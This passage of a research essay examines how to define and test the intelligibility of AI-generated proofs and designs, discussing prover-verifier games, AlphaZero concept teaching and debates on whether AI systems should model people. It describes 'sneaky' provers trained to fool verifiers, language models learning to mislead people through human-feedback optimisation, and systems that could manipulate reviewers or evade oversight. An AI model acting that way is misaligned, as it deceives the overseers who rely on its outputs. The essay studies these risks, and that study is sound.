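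This measure fills a gap in the theory of natural latents, which guarantees that one agent's concept determines another's but doesn't account for how hard the translation is. In the newspaper example, Bob's latent was the pair (U, N1), which determines the national story S, although neither entry alone gives any information about S. A reader who can compare the two entries gets 1 bit about S from the pair, while a reader who can use only one entry gets none. If Bob works out S and adds it as an extra entry, the second reader also gets 1 bit. In the example of the two large primes, multiplying is easy and factorising is hard, so the primes give any realistic reader far more usable information about their product than the product gives about them.

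The formula contains no human psychology. V could be a class of algorithms, such as all programs below a certain size, and the definition would still work. But the result depends on V, which is why *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure "observer-relative". Letting V contain every possible function removes this dependence, but the measure then becomes Shannon's, and the encrypted message counts as perfectly informative. This is some evidence against the no-audience claim, since the measure starts to resemble intelligibility only when we restrict the reader.

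Even the size of V may not describe a reader well enough. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that what a learner can use depends on which patterns it tends to find first (its inductive biases), as well as on which patterns it can represent.

Xu and colleagues require that the readers in their formula can always ignore the text and predict as if they had not seen it, so usable information is never negative. People can't always ignore what they read. In the Island Game experiment of Ai and colleagues, explanations made people worse at winning in three moves. If the players had been able to set the explanations aside, they should have done no worse than the group that never saw them. A variant of the measure that scores single cases can be negative, but its average can't be, so the theory can't account for an explanation that does harm overall.

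The measure also needs a collection of texts, because a text that never varies can't carry information about anything. We can't score one proof on its own, but we can score a set of solutions, some right and some wrong, by whether a reader can tell which are right.

Nobody can list the members of V for human readers. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, met the same difficulty with a different definition. They call one information-processing system interpretable by another, for a given input, if each of its steps closely matches a step that the other could go through. They take a person as the second system and admit that we can't write down how people think. For example, someone may recognise a handwritten 4 as two particular strokes, as one stroke and a plus sign, or by intuition with no steps at all.

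Pan and Zhang test intelligibility by asking people. They show a user what each part of a neural network responds to in some sample images, keep the parts the user finds meaningful, and retrain the rest. Their definition mentions human cognition, but their procedure needs only a person's answers. But users are only reporting that something looks meaningful, so Trout's warning about the feeling of understanding applies to their answers. A test of what the user can do with the network would be better evidence.

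### A small model as the reader

Testing people is slow, so researchers have tried using machines instead. We call a machine or algorithm a proxy reader if we take its success in using a result as a sign that people could use it too. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using language models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old.

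They first trained a model to solve school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became very good at this, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

In the main experiment, Kirchner and colleagues added a small model as the reader, which they call the verifier. The training went in rounds:

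1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. A fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

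Kirchner and colleagues call a prover's solutions legible to a verifier if the verifier accepts the correct ones and is not fooled by incorrect ones. The prover also plays a sneaky role, in which it writes incorrect solutions meant to fool the verifier, to stop the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality.

| Prover | Accuracy on the problems | How well people judged its solutions |
|---|---|---|
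| Before this training | Lowest | Well |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | Highest | Worse |
| Trained with a small verifier | In between | About as well as before training |

The researchers call the last prover's loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Their evidence about people comes from 15,983 judgements by 75 paid checkers, after they had removed four whose answers were no better than chance. They were surprised that legibility to small models carried over to people. This is a success for the idea of a proxy reader, because the verifier had been given no information about human memory or attention.

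The sneaky solutions also became subtler. In a problem from a late round, two people want to paint rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet and split the cost. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky solution is orderly and its plan is right, but it gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it ends up with four gallons instead of three and $100 each instead of $75. The verifier gave this solution a high score. A person with only 45 seconds might well follow the plan and miss the division error.

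The method worked only with some verifiers. Training went much the same for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, the prover's writing became incoherent. When asked how old a girl's father was, it wrote many sentences about introducing useful notation and answered 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were often correct but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they may have chosen poor settings, but they suspect deeper reasons. A very weak verifier may be unable to check anything, and a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. So "a less capable reader" is too vague a description. Researchers have to find out how much less capable the reader should be, and whether people can read the resulting text.

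It is also unclear how much the verifier had already learned about people. Both models had been trained on mathematics written by people, so the proxy had learned from a human style of explanation. Training followed a similar course when Kirchner and colleagues left out the preparatory maths training, but a general language model has also been trained on a great deal of human writing.

Another version of the training had no roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The verifier, a proxy for human readers, became harder to fool over the rounds, but people's judgements did not improve significantly. This evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot study with ten checkers, who saw the solutions in the order of the training rounds over a month. The researchers suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results.

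All of these experiments measured whether people could check a solution, which is only the beginning of Avigad's list. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this is one of many ways to measure legibility and distinguish it from explaining how the model reasoned. The time limit also matters. Nobody could judge the quasi-Riemann manuscripts in 45 seconds, but many more mathematicians could with five years. A definition based on a test therefore has to specify how long readers get and what help they may use.

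### Chess concepts that a machine could learn

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it might have found ideas that people had missed. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas in the program's internal numbers. They represented each candidate concept mathematically and collected chess positions that illustrated it.

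Schut and colleagues used a machine student to decide which candidate concepts were worth showing to people. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet acquired the concept. They trained it on some of the positions and checked whether it then chose the finished program's moves in others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter, for novelty, compared the remaining concepts with human games and removed 27.1% of them. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

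Four grandmasters tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then tried to solve new ones. All four improved. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), emphasises that the method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the new knowledge is or where to start looking.

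This is perhaps the best case for defining intelligibility by a test. The researchers didn't need a theory of how grandmasters think or names for the concepts, because they counted a concept as teachable if the players could use it afterwards.

However, the study had only four players, and all of them were taught the concepts, so we can't separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice with an unusual type of puzzle. The grandmasters also failed to learn a concept that the machine student had learned. Schut and colleagues caution that teaching an AI may differ from teaching people.

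The opposite error, rejecting ideas that people could learn, is harder to detect. Nobody showed the grandmasters the candidates that the machine student couldn't learn. Many of these were probably noise, but people may have been able to learn some of them from a few examples. When a proxy reader is used as a filter, researchers can find its mistaken rejections only by also showing people a sample of what it rejected.

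Later work on chess gives a reason to expect both kinds of error. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program, a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to the program's strength. If a machine student relies on similar representations, a concept may be easy for it to learn because the concept fits those deeper layers, which have no counterpart in a grandmaster.

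### Results that nobody has read yet

A test on readers can show whether a proof is intelligible only after someone has written it. Anyone who wants to write an intelligible proof, or pick one from a thousand candidates, has to judge intelligibility before running the test. For that, they need either a theory of how readers think or examples of proofs that readers have already understood.

One could reply that this difficulty affects how we find out whether a result is intelligible, but not the definition of intelligibility. A sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Similarly, a proof might be intelligible to a group of readers if they would pass the test after studying it, whether or not they ever do. This seems right, and it means the definition itself does not need psychology.

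We know that an untouched sugar lump is soluble because other lumps have dissolved and we know what makes one lump like another. To judge whether an unread proof is intelligible in the same way, we would have to say which proofs are like it. Two proofs can have the same subject and length, and differ only in that one uses a trick the readers know. To group proofs by how readers will respond to them, we need a model of the readers.

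Testing everything on people cannot replace a theory of how they think. At ten pages an hour, one mathematician would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years, to read the 250,000 pages that Alpöge got from Claude. A reader also can't come fresh to the same argument twice. In their main study, Kirchner and colleagues therefore mixed solutions from different stages of training and let nobody work for more than four hours.

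A proxy reader makes the prediction with little effort, but when most candidates are bad, it can accept more bad ones than good ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate proofs are intelligible to people, and the proxy correctly judges 95% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones. It will accept about 9 or 10 of the good proofs and about 50 of the 990 bad ones, so only about one in six of the proofs it accepts would be intelligible. It would still be useful, because people would have to test about 60 proofs instead of 1,000. Schut and colleagues used their machine student as a first filter before a test on grandmasters.

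One could make a proxy more accurate by training it on what people do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) presents Centaur, a model that predicts how people behave in psychology experiments. A similar model trained on mathematicians' attempts to read proofs might predict which new proofs they could follow. It would be a model of human cognition in a plain sense, although building it would not require anyone to write a theory.

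The distinction between a predictor and a theory may not last long, either. Centaur's developers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model built for reasoning, to explain people's choices in one experiment, and turned its explanation into a formal model. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formal model got wrong, and used them to improve the formal model. The final version predicted the choices as well as Centaur did, and people could interpret it. So at least some of what Centaur had learned about people could be stated as a psychological theory.

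A proxy is least reliable when a system trains against it. The 1,000 proofs in the example were a fixed collection, but rewarding a system for the proxy's approval pushes it toward results that the proxy wrongly accepts. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, they continued each round until it solved fewer than one problem in five correctly. By then, its solutions convinced the verifier more than they had at the start. Testing on people during training could catch this early, but their verdicts would then also shape what the system writes.

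## If a reader must be described, must the system that writes the result know the description?

When people judge a system's proofs during training, the system learns about its judges as well as about proofs. According to the separation claim, the system that finds a result doesn't need a model of the reader, because an editor, a panel or another program can have one instead. Some AI safety researchers think a system without a reader model would also be easier to trust.

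### Why ignorance of people might help

Ramana Kumar, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, who worked at the AI safety non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They ask other researchers to put more effort into designing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, without human models. By their definition, a system has a human model if it learns what people want from their statements, behaviour or approval, or if it imitates how people think. A model of the reader inside a system that writes proofs would count as a human model.

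Their main argument depends on the difference between what people want on reflection and what they approve of with limited time and information. There is a similar gap between what readers can do after studying a proof and how clear the proof seems to them.

Suppose we want an AGI to design a mass transit system for a new city but aren't certain it is safe. We run it on made-up data for an imaginary city, then on stranger data to see whether it still works. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether we should use the AGI for the real city depends partly on whether it has a human model. If it knows only about transport, a design probably looks good to us because it is good. But if it also knows what we tend to approve of, that knowledge may be why the design looks good, and our approval is the only check we have. They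 compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the material. The better she does, the less we can learn from her score about how well she knows the subject.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 designs, half of them good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good designs from each system. One system has learned only about transport, and reviewers approve 10% of its bad designs. The other has also learned from reviewers' past verdicts, so its bad designs tend to have flaws that reviewers miss, and reviewers approve 60% of those designs.

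| What the system has learned from | Good designs approved | Bad designs approved | Share of approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport data | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Transport data and reviewers' verdicts | 450 | 300 | 60% |

Before the review, the odds that a design is good are even. Approval raises them to 9 to 1 if the system knows only about transport, but to just 3 to 2 if it also knows about the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant say that the reviewers are no longer an independent audit in the second case.

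However, knowledge of people might also improve the designs, since passengers are people. If the system that had learned from verdicts produced about 857 good designs out of 1,000 instead of 500, 90% of its approved designs would be good too. So the argument gives a reason to prefer a system without that knowledge only if the knowledge helps more with persuading reviewers than with doing the job.

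In mathematics, the argument applies to intelligibility more than to truth. A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive a proof is, so a system could know everything about mathematicians without weakening the evidence that its theorems are true. But only readers can tell us whether a proof is intelligible to them. If a system has learned what makes proofs seem clear, its readers' impression of clarity is weaker evidence that they understand. Their results on a test of their abilities are also weaker evidence if the system has trained on that test.

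Kumar and Garrabrant also think mistakes in building an AGI would do more damage if it had a human model. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of its objective, an objective about puzzles is safer than one about human preferences. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system anticipate people's mistakes, hide what it was doing or manipulate them. Other people could extort things from the system by threatening what it values. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, or might contain parts with goals of their own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this last possibility adds little risk.

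Most of these dangers hardly apply to a simple reader model. A limit on the number of chunks in each step, for example, can't suffer and contains no values that anyone could threaten. But manipulation is still a danger with any reader model that can predict what readers will overlook.

### What leaks in anyway

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to keep information about people out of a system. A transit system is for passengers, so it is hard even to state the task of designing one without describing them. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who set them.

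Reviewers can also select for designs that fool them, even when the system knows nothing about them. If reviewers find a flaw in a design, engineers will probably reject it and debug the system. Over many versions, this favours systems whose flaws reviewers don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker than that of training on human approval, because it acts less often.

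This problem comes from repairs, because engineers fix the flaws that reviewers see and leave the others. If engineers simply asked for another design after each rejection, 90% of the designs they approved from the transport-only system would still be good, however many they had rejected. But if repairs raised the share of bad designs that reviewers approve from 10% to 30% without producing more good designs, only 75% of the approved designs would be good.

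The same could happen with proofs. An AI company might never train its model on readers' reactions but still change the model each time mathematicians complained about its writing. Later versions would then reflect the complaints, including any mistaken ideas the mathematicians had about what helps them.

Kumar and Garrabrant also grant that modelling people may be the best way to do some tasks well, and that it isn't obvious how to make good use of a system that doesn't model them. They don't consider their arguments decisive. They conclude that a system should model people either very well or not at all. But the right choice for finding a result could differ from the right choice for explaining it.

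### Is oversight worth more than ignorance?

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed the question with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind. By then Garrabrant's main reason had changed (Garrabrant and Shah 2021). He now cared most about whether people could look inside a system and check what it was doing. He thought twenty years of work might make it possible to tell whether a superintelligent system was thinking about physics or about people. But if it was thinking about people, he saw no hope of telling whether it was trying to manipulate them or doing its job honestly. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

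A system that tries to suit an explanation to its readers needs a description of them. A good teacher and a clever salesperson both want to know what the listener already believes and what she will find convincing.

Shah replied that systems model people to different degrees, depending mainly on the task and not on who provides the feedback. Shah's main example was iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal to train AI systems repeatedly on the work of human experts who have AI helpers. Shah thought this method could produce a very capable physics system that knew little about people.

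Garrabrant objected that the people in this scheme not only solve physics problems but also oversee how the system reaches its answers. Shah agreed. He said that feedback on results can be almost independent of people, but that there seems to be no human-independent way to judge a process. He guessed that feedback on the process would multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, but would add perhaps 1% in a sales system. Shah said he hadn't appreciated this point before the conversation.

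Shah didn't discuss proofs, but by his criterion, finding a proof is like physics, because a proof checker can give feedback on the result without revealing anything about readers. Explaining the proof is closer to sales, because the result that matters is its effect on the reader's mind. So Shah's view that the task matters most also gives a reason to assign the two jobs to different systems.

Shah still thought overseeing a system's reasoning was worth more than keeping the system ignorant of people. Without feedback on its process, a system would have to use something like evolution to discover how to reason, and people might not understand the reasoning it found. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real risk. He thought it was different in kind from the risk that a system knows enough about people to evade oversight, and he wasn't sure which was worse.

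Shah also thought that a system's ignorance of people would protect them only for a while. A system that was somewhat smarter than people but knew little about them would struggle to deceive them. But a far more intelligent system might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about people, and it could do so very quickly. Shah expected a system trained with oversight to learn something about people, but he thought the oversight would be good enough to prevent manipulation. He considered this approach more than a hundred times as likely to work as one without human models. Garrabrant wasn't satisfied with either approach and wanted researchers to keep both options open.

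These are guesses about systems that didn't exist, and neither man offered experimental evidence. But Shah's position depends on intelligibility, because people can judge how a system reached its answer only if they can follow its reasoning. Teaching the system to write reasoning that its overseers can follow would also teach it something about them.

### Where the facts about readers can sit

If somebody has to describe the readers, the description could be in at least five places.

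| Place | What the system that finds the result learns about readers | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification | Only what the specification states or implies | Whatever its authors forgot |
| The training data | How people write and reason, if people wrote the data | Independence from readers |
| The scoring of outputs | What the scorer accepts, including what it overlooks | Some of the score's value as evidence |
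| A separate translator | Nothing from the translator's training | Any simpler argument that the system didn't find |
| The effort of people who study the result | Nothing, unless their complaints lead to changes | Their time, and any ideas they can't extract |

Apart from the options that reveal nothing, a written specification tells the system the least about readers. A capacity limit between 1 and 16 gives it at most 4 bits of information. A list that records whether readers know each of 50,000 definitions and theorems contains at most 50,000 bits, or about six kilobytes, the size of a few pages of plain text. People could read everything they had told the system. But Kumar and Garrabrant point out that explicit specifications usually leave out things that people care about. For example, a limit on the size of each step doesn't limit the number of steps. A system could find such loopholes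 just by searching for text that meets the specification, without knowing anything about people.

Training data can reveal far more about readers than a readability target does, so withholding the target from a language model trained on mathematics textbooks would not keep it from learning about them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in computer-generated virtual worlds, which would teach it much less about people than human text and video would. Garrabrant later suggested that a system might learn some mathematics the way Go programs learned by playing against themselves. Shah mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of scientific work that needs no model of people. But he thought general reasoning would be much easier to learn from people than to discover from scratch.

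Scoring may be the most dangerous place to use the description, because the system is under direct pressure to get a high score. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites experiments by two groups in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people, as the audit argument predicts. The paper itself asks whether an assistant that shares a person's goals might still withhold information for that person's benefit. Good explanations leave things out too, so an omission alone doesn't show whether a system is teaching or misleading. Scoring only for correctness avoids the problem, but Kirchner and colleagues found that it can make solutions harder for people to check.

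Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considered withholding information from a system for a related reason. A system that learns to answer people's questions may learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. Honesty might be easier to learn if the system knew too little about people to predict them well. But hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system seemed to Christiano like "security through obscurity". He also pointed out that training a system to answer questions can already provide enough information to infer how people see the world. The same would be true of readers' scores, since a million yes-or-no verdicts can contain up to a million bits, twenty times as much as the list of 50,000 definitions and theorems.

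One system can find the result while a separate translator rewrites it for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tests a version of this by training a translator to turn a fixed solver's solutions into a form that can pass a verifier's checks. Because the solver is fixed, it can't learn anything from the verifier, and its answers don't become less accurate. The game between translator and verifier should lead to translations that are checkable and faithful to the original solution. In the experiments, training was stable and legibility improved without the loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues had found.

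These results are encouraging for the separation claim but don't yet establish it for human readers, because the improvement in legibility was qualitative and the paper leaves studies with people to future work. Another possible reason Kirchner and colleagues' models became less accurate, according to the paper, is that they had no chance to reason before writing their solutions. If so, a single system that reasoned first might keep more of its accuracy.

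A translator has a reader model, so the audit argument applies to it too. The risk should be smaller, because people or programs can compare its text with the original. That comparison can fail, as it seems to have for the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. A faithful translator also can't provide an argument that the original doesn't contain. If the original contains no readable proof, a system would have to search for a different one with readers in mind, so it would need to know something about them.

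Readers can also do the work of understanding a system that knows nothing about them, as grandmasters did when they studied AlphaZero's concepts. This is the clearest such case, but it also took a good deal of work by Schut and colleagues, who could teach only the concepts their methods could find.

### A system that studies its reader

Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, has since argued that the system itself should model the reader. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should help people understand it through conversation. As they talk, the model would work out what the user knows and where she is confused, and the user would come to understand the model better. The model should take the initiative, for example by offering clarifications that the user didn't ask for.

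They argue that without a picture of the user, a model has to guess what she needs. It might explain simple ideas well by using a lot of computation on a single answer, but for complex ones it would have to rely on luck or on saying far too much. They say a written specification for a whole audience has a similar weakness, because even experts who went to the same school and work on the same project will probably prefer different ways of understanding the subject.

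The chess example builds on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone but manageable with guidance. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then design puzzles at the edge of her ability and introduce a new concept step by step.

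This example and the others in the paper are hypothetical. The paper reports no experiment comparing a tutor that has a model of its student with one that doesn't. To run one, researchers could teach two groups of players the same concepts and let the tutor adapt to only one group.

Kim and colleagues accept much of Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about deception. They say agentic interpretability may not be the right tool for a model that deceives successfully, and that a model's picture of its user may change its behaviour in subtle and undesired ways. For high-stakes safety work, they think inspecting a model's internals may be better. In 2025 they thought the most advanced models were still mostly cooperative, and that people should use this period to catch up. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internals, because a deceptive model would have to keep its story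 consistent with what the researchers could see.

Such a tutor is hard to evaluate because the student's replies are part of the method and no two conversations are alike. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for students during development, but consider tests on people essential. In one proposed test, the student sees new cases, such as chess positions, and predicts whether the model's concept applies to them. A tutor that only made her feel she had understood would fail this test.

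But the test compares the student with the model, so she could pass it by learning the model's mistakes. In chess, she can check the concept by playing opponents, and in mathematics a proof checker can catch a false theorem. The designers of a transit system have no equally quick check, and a tutor that knew how they thought could teach them to approve of its bad designs.
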